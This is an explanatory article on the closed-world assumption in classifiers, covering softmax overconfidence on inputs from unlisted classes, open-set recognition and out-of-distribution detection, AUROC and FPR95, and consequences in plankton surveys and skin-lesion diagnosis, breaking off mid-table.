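# The closed-world assumption in classifiers: what happens when the right label is not on the list

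## What does a classifier assume about its list of labels?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, or classes. A spam filter sorts emails into "spam" and "not spam", a postal scanner sorts handwritten marks into the ten digits, and a phone app names the dish in a photograph of a meal. Developers fix the list of classes, called the label set, before training starts. Classes on the list are known classes, any class missing from it is an unknown class, and an input from an unknown class is an unknown input.

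Suppose a food app's classifier has only three labels: pizza, quiche and salad. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, begins with a classifier of this sort, whose users also upload selfies.

### From labeled examples to a single answer

Developers build such an app by supervised learning. They collect thousands of photographs, attach one of the three labels to each, and train a neural network on the pairs. For every photograph the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

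pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to that class, and n is the number of classes. Suppose a photograph produces logits of 4 for pizza, 2 for quiche and 1 for salad. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the app returns "pizza", the class with the largest probability. That probability, 0.84, is the confidence, which people often read as how sure the model is.

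Training uses a penalty called cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The penalty is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps to lower the average penalty. Since every training photograph has one of the three labels, lowering the penalty on a photograph always means raising the probability of a known class, and no example shows what the network should output for a selfie.

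### The closed-world assumption

The closed-world assumption is that every input belongs to some class in the label set. Developers rarely write it down, but it is built into the arithmetic, because the three probabilities always sum to one and leave nothing for a fourth possibility. In *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification*, Fei and Liu (2016) describe the usual setting, where developers train a classifier on a fixed set of m classes and apply it only to data from those classes. In their example of where this fails, a researcher collects posts on a few topics from a source that covers many more.

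Some authors use "closed-world assumption" for a stronger condition. Yang and colleagues use it to mean that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which would also exclude a pizza photographed in an unfamiliar style. Whether a correct label exists depends on the weaker condition, that the list is complete.

The term "closed-world assumption" comes from logic. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) is about programs that answer questions by proving statements from a database. An airline's database, for example, lists the flights that exist and omits the far larger number that don't. If it has no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse on Air Canada flight 103, a user concludes that the flight doesn't make that connection. Reiter made this inference a rule, under which any basic positive fact that can't be proved from the database counts as false. The rule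 assumes that the recorded knowledge has no gaps. Under the opposite, open-world assumption, a fact with a missing entry could be true or false.

Both senses treat a list as complete, but they lead to different conclusions. Under Reiter's rule, a statement missing from the list is false, whereas a classifier's assumption is that one of the listed labels is correct. The two can conflict, because a classifier's assumption, such as "This dish is pizza, quiche or salad", has the form "A or B". Reiter showed that his rule produces a contradiction when a database contains only a statement of that form, because neither A nor B can be proved, so both count as false under the rule.

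In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (1981), Reiter separated the closed-world assumption from domain closure, the assumption that the individuals in the database are all the individuals that exist. Domain closure is closer to what a classifier assumes. With "classes" in place of "individuals", it is very nearly the assumption behind a label set. Smets (2013), in *About Updating*, a paper on how to revise degrees of belief, uses "closed-world assumption" to mean that a list of possible answers is exhaustive. He points out that under this assumption, "the answer is not in this group" is equivalent to "the answer is in the rest of the list". Without the assumption, the two are not equivalent, because the answer may not be on the list.

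Smets illustrates the difference with an election in which two of five candidates die before polling day. Of 100 voters, 13 had named only those two. If blank votes count, 13 percent of the vote goes to nobody. If only votes for the surviving candidates count, the percentages are recalculated over the other 87 voters. Softmax works in the second way, scaling the support for the known classes to total 100 percent, however much or little there is.

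### When the assumption is harmless

For some tasks the labels cover every case by definition. A whole number is even or odd, and a bank transfer either exceeds a legal limit or does not. In other tasks somebody controls the inputs, as when a factory line carries only three kinds of part. The closed-world assumption also holds for the airline database, because the airline decides which flights exist.

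The same task can be closed in testing and open in use. Tests of face identification have mostly assumed that everyone on camera is enrolled in the gallery, the stored set of known faces. Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017) object in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* that in real systems only a fraction of the faces belong to enrolled people.

*The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) shows how to make any list exhaustive by adding one element that is true exactly when all the others are false. "Pizza" and "not pizza", for example, logically cover everything. But a network has to learn "not pizza" from examples, and the developers can photograph only a small part of what that label includes, such as selfies, bicycles and tax forms.

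### Open-set recognition and its neighbors

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gives the standard definition of the task when the list of labels is incomplete. It distinguishes classification, which picks among a given set of classes, from recognition, which picks out some familiar classes in a much larger space of unfamiliar things. In open-set recognition, inputs may belong to classes that were absent from training, and the system must either assign each input to a known class or label it unknown. The paper defines the goal as finding the function that minimizes the sum of the training error and a penalty for giving known labels to inputs far from any training example.

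They also propose a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are those that the system has to identify. If the food app trains on its three dishes, has to identify those three, and meets 21 classes in use, its openness is 1 − √(6/24), or 50 percent. Openness is zero when there are no unknown classes and approaches 100 percent as their number grows, which Scheirer and colleagues expect in almost any unconstrained real-world problem. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, found that the formula can give a negative result, as it does with 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes. They replace the number of target classes in the formula with the number of training classes. The food app's openness stays the same because it has three of each.

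Several neighboring fields work on much the same problem under other names. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Most researchers take "distribution" to refer to the classes, and Yang and colleagues find that, under this reading, OOD detection and open-set recognition address the same problem. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split one dataset, training on some classes and holding back the rest as unknowns, while researchers in OOD detection train on one dataset and use others as unknowns. Open-set researchers also discourage using extra training data, which OOD researchers permit.

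Novelty detection requires a system only to decide whether an input is new, not to sort familiar inputs into classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes open-set recognition as training on K of N classes, and one-class classification as the case where K is 1. For example, a one-class detector could learn only from pizzas and flag everything else.

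### What can change between training and use

Researchers call the appearance of new classes after training semantic shift, as when someone uploads an apple tart to the food app. In covariate shift, inputs look different but their classes stay the same, as when someone photographs a pizza by candlelight. The app should normally reject the tart, because it has no correct label for it, but still return "pizza" for the dim photograph. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk work such as classifying medical images, where a system may reasonably reject anything that differs from its training data.

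Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, divide the fields differently. They propose that open-set recognition deals with semantic shift (new classes) and OOD detection with covariate shift (changes in style, for example). The field's tests give this some support, because a second dataset usually differs from the first in style as well as in classes, and a detector could succeed by picking up the style. But when Wang, Vaze and Han ran methods from each field on the other's benchmarks, methods that did well on one tended to do well on the other. The disagreement therefore matters more for interpreting a test result than for choosing a method.

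Unknown inputs also differ in how much they resemble the known classes. A near unknown closely resembles one of them, as the apple tart resembles a quiche. A far unknown, such as a selfie, resembles none. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) apply this distinction to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Their near unknowns are photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and their far unknowns are digits, textures and scenery. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 varied classes, they could not separate near from far by meaning, so they used how well existing detectors performed on each dataset. Detectors do worse on near unknowns for both collections, but the ImageNet result follows partly from how the datasets were sorted.

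Classes outside the label set also differ in whether the developers had examples of them. Geng and colleagues, borrowing from Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "known knowns", call the classes with examples known unknowns. If the makers of the food app collect photographs of pets and receipts and mark them "none of these", pets and receipts become known unknowns. Unknown unknowns are classes the developers had no information about during training. If car dashboards are among them, the app may accept a photograph of one even if it rejects every pet.

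### Two kinds of doubt

Suppose a user photographs a round dish in a dark restaurant. The crust is visible but the filling is not, so the dish could be a pizza or a quiche. The doubt is about which of two known labels is right, and a better photograph would settle it. Now suppose the user photographs an apple tart in full daylight, and the list has no label for apple tart. The doubt is now about whether any label is right, and better light will not help.

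Doubt about which label fits best and doubt about whether any label is right can each occur without the other. Among the app's three options, "quiche" fits the tart far better than "pizza" or "salad", so the choice may look easy even though all three labels are wrong. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of work on open-world recognition, summarizes the distinction as "uncertain is not unknown". Developers have long built classifiers with a reject option, which withhold an answer when confidence is low. Geng and colleagues observe that these classifiers still work under the closed-world assumption. The reject option is meant to keep them from mistaking one known class for another.

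Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, likewise distinguish predicting whether a classifier will get an input wrong from predicting whether the input comes from a different distribution. They then use one number, the confidence, for both. This might lose information, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 5, 5 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 0, 0 and −5 (about 0.50, 0.50 and 0.003), so the confidence is the same even though two known classes score high in the first case and none does in the second.

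### Two measures of detection

A system that rejects unknown inputs gives each input a detection score, with higher values meaning the input is more likely to be known. It rejects any input whose score falls below a threshold. Giving an unknown input a known label is called a false acceptance. Researchers mostly compare detection scores by two measures, AUROC and FPR95.

Suppose the food app receives 20 photographs of known dishes and 5 unknown inputs. Ten of the photographs of known dishes score 0.9, nine score 0.6 and one scores 0.3. The unknown inputs score 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2.

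AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. Pairing each of the 20 known dishes with each of the 5 unknown ones gives 100 pairs. The known dish scores higher in 10 of the pairs with the unknown dish at 0.8, in 10 with the one at 0.7, in 19 each with those at 0.5 and 0.4, and in all 20 with the one at 0.2. The total is 78, so the AUROC is 0.78. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

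FPR95, the false positive rate at 95 percent, is the share of unknown inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of known inputs, so lower is better. In the example, that threshold is 0.6, which accepts 19 of the 20 known dishes. It also accepts two of the five unknown inputs, the ones at 0.8 and 0.7, so the FPR95 is 40 percent.

Neither measure reflects how common unknown inputs are. An app that receives one selfie a year and an app that receives one a minute could have the same figures. Published values of FPR95 also need careful reading because the definition depends on which group counts as "positive". Yang and colleagues treat the known inputs as positive, as in the calculation above. Zhang and colleagues treat the unknown ones as positive, so their figure is the share of known inputs that a system wrongly flags when it catches 95 percent of the unknowns. In the example,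 reaching 95 percent means catching all five unknowns, which requires flagging everything that scores 0.8 or less. That includes 10 of the 20 known dishes, so the FPR95 is 50 percent instead of 40.

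## What does a classifier do with an input from outside the list?

The food app processes a selfie exactly as it processes a photo of a pizza, so it returns one of its three labels. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) reports that a network trained on ImageNet labeled a photograph of rocks "baseball" and a fish from an unknown class "hammerhead shark".

The classifier therefore has to give the input a wrong label, but it doesn't have to do so with high confidence. If the three logits were equal, each class would get a probability of one third, and the user could at least see from the low confidence that the label might be wrong. In practice, confidence on unknown inputs is often much higher, for several separate reasons.

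### Softmax compares the classes only with each other

Suppose a photograph of a pizza produces logits of 6 for pizza, 2 for quiche and 1 for salad, and a selfie produces −4, −8 and −9 for the same labels. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same for both images, so both get probabilities of about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. Each of the selfie's logits is 10 lower than the pizza's, which makes its exponentials smaller by the same factor, and that factor cancels when softmax divides them by their sum.

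This happens because adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), which cancels when softmax divides by the sum. The selfie's logits are the pizza's with 10 subtracted from each. Training does not fix the overall level of the logits either, since the penalty depends only on the probabilities. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), a paper on correcting the probabilities that networks produce, treats the level as arbitrary for this reason. It warns that some correction methods use the raw logits, so a shift that doesn't change the original probabilities can completely determine the corrected ones.

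Confidence can also rise without any change in the winning logit. If the logits are 1 for pizza and 0 for both quiche and salad, pizza gets a probability of 0.58. If the other two logits fall to −5, pizza gets 0.995. As Bendale and Boult point out, lowering the scores of the other classes shrinks the denominator in softmax. A classifier can therefore label a selfie as pizza with near certainty just because the selfie resembles quiche and salad even less.

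### The probability assumes that the answer is on the list

The same problem arises with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose the app's only labels are pizza and quiche, and users photograph the two equally often. An image's likelihood for a class is how probable such an image is among photographs of that class. Suppose a selfie has a likelihood of 10⁻⁶ for pizza and 10⁻⁹ for quiche, so it would be a very strange photograph of either. Bayes' rule multiplies each likelihood by the class's prior, which is how common the class is, and divides by the sum of these products. The priors are equal and cancel, so the probability of pizza is 10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁹), or 99.9 percent.

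Now suppose 1 percent of uploads are selfies, the other 99 percent are photos of the two dishes, and the image has a likelihood of 10⁻³ among selfies.

| Class | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 0.495 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.95 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7% |
| Quiche | 0.495 | 10⁻⁹ | 4.95 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.005% |
| Selfie | 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 95.3% |

Pizza is still a thousand times as probable as quiche, so the first calculation contained no mistake. It gave the probability of pizza on the condition that the image shows a pizza or a quiche. *Generalized ODIN* (2020), a paper on detecting unknown inputs, traces this condition to an "implicit closed world assumption" and writes it out as a quotient:

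p(pizza | image, class on the list) = p(pizza and class on the list | image) / p(class on the list | image)

In the example, the numerator is 4.716 percent and the denominator is 4.721 percent, which again gives 99.9 percent. Salehi and colleagues observe that this form makes the source of overconfidence easier to see, because dividing one small number by another can give a large one. Every training example belongs to a known class, so the denominator is always one during training and the network has no chance to learn to estimate it.

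The network also could not calculate the denominator from the known classes alone, because the denominator depends on how common the image is among selfies, and the training data contain no selfies. If the image were as rare among selfies as it is among pizzas, with a likelihood of 10⁻⁶ for both, the probability of "selfie" would be only about 2 percent, even though the figures for pizza and quiche would be unchanged.

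Training with cross-entropy loss pushes a real network's outputs directly toward the conditional probability of each label given the input, so the network doesn't compute likelihoods. This works to the extent that new inputs resemble the training examples. When a food classifier is given a selfie, its output depends on what it happened to learn from photographs of food.

### The network learns what separates the known classes

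A network first turns each image into a list of numbers called features, then computes each logit as a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. Training favors features that help tell the known classes apart, so a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs brings no benefit if "dog" is not on the list.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, on the airplane, cat and truck classes from CIFAR-10. It reached 95 percent accuracy on those classes. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats. They also tried to detect the dogs with a score based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the center of the nearest known class, adjusted for how widely the training features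 spread. The score's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks by features such as fur or a face, which dogs also have. The logits can't separate dogs from cats any better, because the network computes them from the same features. Li and colleagues argue from this that detectors based on ordinary classifiers are flawed in principle, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. Dogs closely resemble one of the network's known classes, and telling three very different classes apart requires few fine distinctions.

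A classifier may confidently mislabel an unknown input even if the input does not resemble a known class as a whole. In another of their examples, a network that sorts cats from dogs may mislabel an airplane that happens to have a feature the network uses to tell the two animals apart.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that have such features and nothing else in common with the class. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts from random images, changes them at random, and keeps the highest-confidence image found for each class. They first targeted a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Within 50 rounds, every run of the search found images for all ten digits that the network labeled with at least 99.99 percent confidence but people could not recognize as digits.

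A network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool. When the algorithm changed pixels one by one, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was about 22 percent after 20,000 rounds, although images for 45 classes reached 99 percent. The researchers then generated images with a method that favors regular patterns, such as symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 rounds the median was 88 percent, similar to the network's confidence on natural photographs.

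Many of these images contained recognizable fragments of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" combined the orange of a starfish with the blue of water. Some images repeated a fragment many times, and when the researchers deleted a few of the copies, confidence often fell slightly. The search only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others on the list, not every feature of the real object.

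The images for cats and dogs got lower confidence than the rest. ImageNet has many breeds of both, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had trouble finding an image that scored high for one breed without also scoring high for similar ones. This would fit softmax, which gives a class a high probability only if the other classes score low. Another explanation they offer is that the network was trained on more images of cats and dogs and was therefore harder to fool.

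The researchers trained a second ImageNet network with the same design but a different random starting point. It gave about 64 percent of the images the same label as the first network did, so the images were not simply quirks of one network. However, both networks were more than 99 percent confident on only about 6 percent of the images. When the researchers averaged the outputs of three networks with different designs, the search still found images with at least 90 percent confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

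Their leading explanation is that a classifier divides the space of possible images among its classes, so a class can receive far more of the space than its examples occupy. An image in the "baseball" region, far from any boundary, gets high confidence even if no training photograph lies near it. These experiments show that a search can find such images, but not how often a user would upload one by accident, since the algorithm selected for high confidence at every step.

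### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks consist of weighted sums with rectified linear units, or ReLUs, between them. A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence of such a network approaches one as almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger number, which moves it far from the training data.

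Suppose a classifier sorts fruit into cherries and apples by diameter, d, in centimeters. The logit for "cherry" is always 3, and the logit for "apple" is max(0, d − 2), which is a ReLU. A cherry of 2 cm gives logits of 3 and 0, so the classifier labels it "cherry" with a confidence of 0.953. An apple of 8 cm gives 3 and 6, so it is labeled "apple" with the same confidence. At 5 cm the logits are equal, and each label has a probability of 0.5. A watermelon of 25 cm gives 3 and 23, so the classifier labels it "apple" with a confidence of 0.999999998, far higher than for the 8 cm apple. The apple logit had to rise between 2 and 8 cm to fit the training data, and nothing stops it from rising at the same rate for larger fruit.

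The general proof follows the same pattern. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying x by a growing α moves the input along a straight line away from zero. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to a region after leaving it, and since there are finitely many, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others increases without limit, so the softmax probability of its class approaches one.

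The theorem requires that no two classes have logits with identical slopes in the same region. The fruit sorter violates this condition below 2 cm, where both logits are flat, so its confidence in "cherry" stays at 0.953 however small the fruit. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak, because they find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it in every region extending to infinity. "Almost any" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the fastest growth. The result covers most common components of image networks, including convolutional layers, residual layers and pooling.

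It does not automatically cover networks that use smooth functions in place of ReLUs. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a network that uses one such function, the GELU. The network's errors grew on both sides, although a single GELU grows steadily on one side and flattens out toward zero on the other.

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single layer normalization step, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard average and spread, keeps a trained network's outputs within fixed bounds, however far the input lies from the data. Their proof is for infinitely wide networks that predict quantities instead of classes, but they found the same behavior in small experiments with networks of ordinary size. Bounded logits can still give high confidence. With two classes, for example,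 a gap of 10 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.99995.

For ReLU networks without such a step, the theorem rules out some simple repairs. Rejecting inputs with low confidence does not help, because a distant input gets higher confidence than most known ones. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, only increases the distance at which an input gets the same high confidence. Softmax alone does not cause the problem. Hein and colleagues also analyzed radial basis function networks, which use softmax too, but whose logits are sums of bumps centered on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the confidence falls toward one divided by the number of classes.

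To test the theorem, they took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until a network was 99.9 percent confident. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of four networks. The last column of the table shows the results after they returned the pixel values to the valid range for images.

| Network trained on | Median multiplier needed for 99.9% confidence | Share still above 95% confidence within the allowed range |
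|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes of objects) | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of objects) | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The theorem is limited mainly by the allowed range of inputs. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, so no photograph can be a thousand times brighter than white. The theorem applies more directly to inputs without a fixed maximum, such as distances or incomes. Even so, the last column suggests that scaling is an effective way to make valid images that get high confidence even though they show nothing.

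### An extra output that outgrows the others

One might try to fix the fruit sorter by adding a third output, "neither". In a standard network this does not remove the problem, because the new logit also grows at a constant rate and another class may grow faster. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, designed an extra output that always wins in the end. Their method, PreLoad, squares each feature before computing the extra logit:

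extra logit = w₁g₁² + w₂g₂² + … + b

Here g₁, g₂ and so on are the features, b is a constant, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on must all be positive. The ordinary logits use the features without squaring them. As the features grow, their squares grow faster, so the extra logit overtakes the rest.

The fruit sorter has one feature, g = max(0, d − 2). Suppose the extra logit, for "neither", is 0.1g² − 3. For an apple 8 cm wide, g is 6 and the extra logit is 0.6, well below the apple logit of 6, so the confidence in "apple" only falls from 0.953 to 0.948. For the watermelon, g is 23 and the extra logit is 49.9, against 23 for "apple". The sorter outputs "neither" for any fruit wider than about 14.4 cm.

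Rashid and colleagues proved that with this extra output, confidence in a known class can't approach one as an input is scaled up, no matter which network produces the features. For ReLU networks, under nearly the same condition as in the earlier theorem, they proved that the classifier assigns almost any input to the extra class once the input is scaled up far enough. They also remark that networks with layer normalization don't have the original problem because their logits stay bounded.

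The network still needs examples of unknown inputs to place the boundary sensibly, so the researchers trained the extra output on 300,000 assorted images. They then tested networks on noise multiplied by 10,000. On all five training datasets, standard networks accepted almost all of the noise, with an FPR95 between 99 and 100 percent, while PreLoad's FPR95 was zero. An ordinary extra class, trained on the same images but without the squares, gave erratic results, with an average FPR95 from zero to 80 percent depending on the dataset.

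The squares made little difference on realistic unknown images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 51.1 percent for a standard network, 5.7 percent with an ordinary extra class and 6.0 percent with PreLoad. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 77.2, 27.5 and 25.9 percent. Most of the improvement on these images therefore seems to come from training an extra class on examples, with little added by the guarantee about distant inputs. It is unclear how much extrapolation contributes to errors on ordinary photographs.

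### What happens with ordinary photographs

Many researchers have concluded that softmax probabilities can't reveal unknown inputs. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects such statements from the literature. According to one, softmax can reliably capture only the uncertainty that comes from the data itself, as when an image could belong to either of two known classes.

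Hein and colleagues found that their networks were less confident, on average, on images from outside the list than on known ones. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.74 on classrooms. Their MNIST network averaged 0.99 on digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters and 0.65 on clothing. These values are far too high for images with no correct label, but a detector needs only a difference between known and unknown inputs. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that using confidence to detect unknown inputs gives an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99 on common tests, and that methods designed to improve on it typically add only 0.01 to 0.05.

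They attribute this partly to how deep networks respond to unfamiliar images. Each feature responds to a pattern that was useful in training, and an unknown image usually contains few of those patterns or combines them in unusual ways, so the features and logits tend to be smaller. Subtracting a constant from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but shrinking the logits toward zero brings them closer together. Halving the pizza's logits of 6, 2 and 1, for example, lowers the confidence from 0.976 to 0.82. Softmax gives the selfie with logits of −4, −8 and −9 the same 0.976 confidence as the pizza, but real selfies may often produce logits closer to 3, 1 and 0.5.

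To check this account, the researchers trained a network on black-and-white digits, 9 pixels by 9, and gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence all somewhat resembled digits. The researchers argue that diagrams of simple one- or two-dimensional classifiers, like the fruit sorter, mislead people about images. With a single measurement, the obvious way to make an unfamiliar input is to increase the number, which also raises the confidence, but an unfamiliar photograph is usually not a brighter version of a familiar one.

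The arrangement of the classes in the last layer also affects how well a network detects unknown inputs. Trained networks tend to space the classes evenly, which leaves more room between them for inputs that get low confidence. When Pearce and colleagues forced a small network to space the classes unevenly, accuracy on the known classes stayed around 99.5 percent, but detection of unknown inputs got worse.

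Pearce and colleagues then estimated how much each cause contributes to the remaining errors. They trained networks on each of five datasets (MNIST, clothing, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), using the other four as unknowns. A score based on how evenly softmax spreads the probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.884. A second score, based on whether an input's features fell where the training features were dense, did not use softmax and reached 0.926. They attribute the difference of 0.042 to softmax, mostly to its high confidence in regions beyond the training data. The second score was still 0.074 short of a perfect 1, which they attribute to overlap, where known and unknown inputs have the same features. This split is correct only if their measure of density was accurate, because any error in it would also count as overlap.

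By this estimate, the problem with the dogs is more common in ordinary images than the problem with the watermelon. It is also easier to reduce by training on more varied data. When the researchers adapted a network already trained on ImageNet to smaller tasks, such as classifying flowers or satellite images, the softmax score alone reached an average AUROC of 0.995. But they drew the unknown inputs from unrelated datasets, and they caution that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of unknowns. Those would include the near unknowns that classifiers often accept with high confidence.

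## What harm do these errors do in practice?

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests on stored images and texts, which measure how often labels are wrong but not what harm follows. One exception is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, where such an error was one of several failures that contributed.

### Why nobody notices

When the food app labels a selfie "quiche", it returns a label and a confidence, just as it does for a real quiche. If the app then looks up the calories, the lookup succeeds and the app adds a slice of quiche to the user's food diary, without crashing or showing an error message.

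Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem either. Developers usually hold back some of their labeled images and measure accuracy, the share of those images that the classifier labels correctly. The held-back images come from the same classes as the training images, so the correct label for each one is on the classifier's list. For example, *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* reports 91.47 percent accuracy on skin images in eight diagnostic categories. That figure would be the same whether the classifier handled a ninth condition well or badly.

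The collection comes from a 2019 competition run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), whose official test set did include other conditions. Alptekin, Dalkilic and Isik (2026) used this test set in *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, but first removed the images of those conditions because their system has outputs only for the original eight. This removed one image in four, cutting the set from 8,238 images to 6,191. On the rest, the system's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on each of the eight categories, was 0.65. If the removed images counted as a ninth category, the system would get all of them wrong, and the average would fall to 0.58. The paper's methods section explains the exclusion, but its abstract gives the 0.65 without mentioning it.

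A common safeguard is to have a person check the outputs with low confidence. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this would miss. The researchers trained classifiers on three collections of plankton photographs, then tested them on organisms and debris from categories left out of training. The classifiers labeled 96 to 98 percent of the known images correctly. Their average confidence was about 0.97 on known images and between 0.71 and 0.82 on unknown ones, but many unknown images still scored very high. The table shows what would happen if a reviewer checked every image with a confidence below 0.90.

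| Collection | Known images sent to the reviewer | Unknown images that the reviewer never sees |
|---|---|---|
| Baltic Sea zooplankton | 10.8% | 28.0% |
| Baltic Sea phytoplankton | 8.6% | 50.4% |
| Plankton from a Swiss lake | 8.4% | 38.5% |

Things that aren't organisms could get higher confidence scores than unknown organisms. In the zooplankton collection, 57 percent of the images of bubbles and fibers had a confidence of at least 0.90, compared with 24 percent of the images of unknown organisms. In the lake collection, the two groups were about equal.

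### False counts in plankton surveys

Biologists monitor plankton because changes in the mix of species can be a sign of pollution, harmful blooms or other disturbances. They care more about each group's share of the whole sample than about any single photograph. Chen and colleagues found that the classifiers put most images from a given unknown category into one or a few known ones, which inflates the counts of those few instead of adding a little to every category. In the zooplankton collection, the classifiers labeled most bivalves (the group that includes mussels and clams) as gastropods (snails and their relatives), and many fibers as calanoid copepods, a type of small crustacean.

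Suppose a sample contains 40 gastropods, 40 copepods and 20 bivalves, and the classifier labels every bivalve a gastropod. The survey then reports 60 gastropods, 50% more than there are. If the classifier had spread the bivalves evenly over ten known categories, it would have reported 42. This bias also distorts trends. If the number of bivalves doubles the next year while the number of gastropods stays the same, the survey shows gastropods increasing.

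To measure the error for a whole community, Chen and colleagues add up the differences between the estimated and true shares of all groups, with "unknown" as one of the groups, and divide by two:

distortion = ½ × (|estimated share₁ − true share₁| + |estimated share₂ − true share₂| + …)

In the example, the gastropods' share is 0.20 too high and the unknown share is 0.20 too low, so the distortion is 0.20. It would also be 0.20 if the bivalves were spread evenly across the known labels. The distortion therefore measures how much of the sample is in the wrong group, but not whether one species appears to be blooming. If a classifier must always choose a known label, its distortion can never be lower than the true share of unknown images.

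The researchers built artificial communities by drawing 500 images at a time from their collections, varying the mix of species and the share of unknowns. On the lake images, a classifier that could not reject any input had an average distortion of 0.199, so about a fifth of the sample ended up in the wrong group. Rejecting doubtful images can reduce this error, but rejecting too many makes common species look rare. These laboratory results show how a survey could go wrong, but not that a monitoring program has ever announced a false bloom for this reason.

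### Skin conditions missing from the list

Rare diseases can be common as a group. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used 14,427 cases from clinics in California and Hawaii. The 26 most common skin conditions made up roughly 80 percent of the cases, and 199 others made up the rest, some with only a single case. A classifier trained only on the 26 would have no correct label for about one patient in five. Classifier confidence was not much help in finding these patients, with an AUROC of only 0.72 for detecting conditions absent from training.

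The ISIC competition shows which wrong labels such patients might get. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the entries of 64 teams. The teams trained their algorithms on 25,331 images of eight conditions. The organizers told them that the test would also include other conditions, which the algorithms should put in a ninth category. Most of these other conditions were harmless, such as scars, eczema and psoriasis.

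The 25 best algorithms put only 11 percent of these images in the ninth category, which is what guessing among nine options would give. They labeled 47 percent as one of three cancers:

| Label given to images of unlisted conditions | Share |
|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 32.4% |
| Melanoma | 7.8% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 6.9% |

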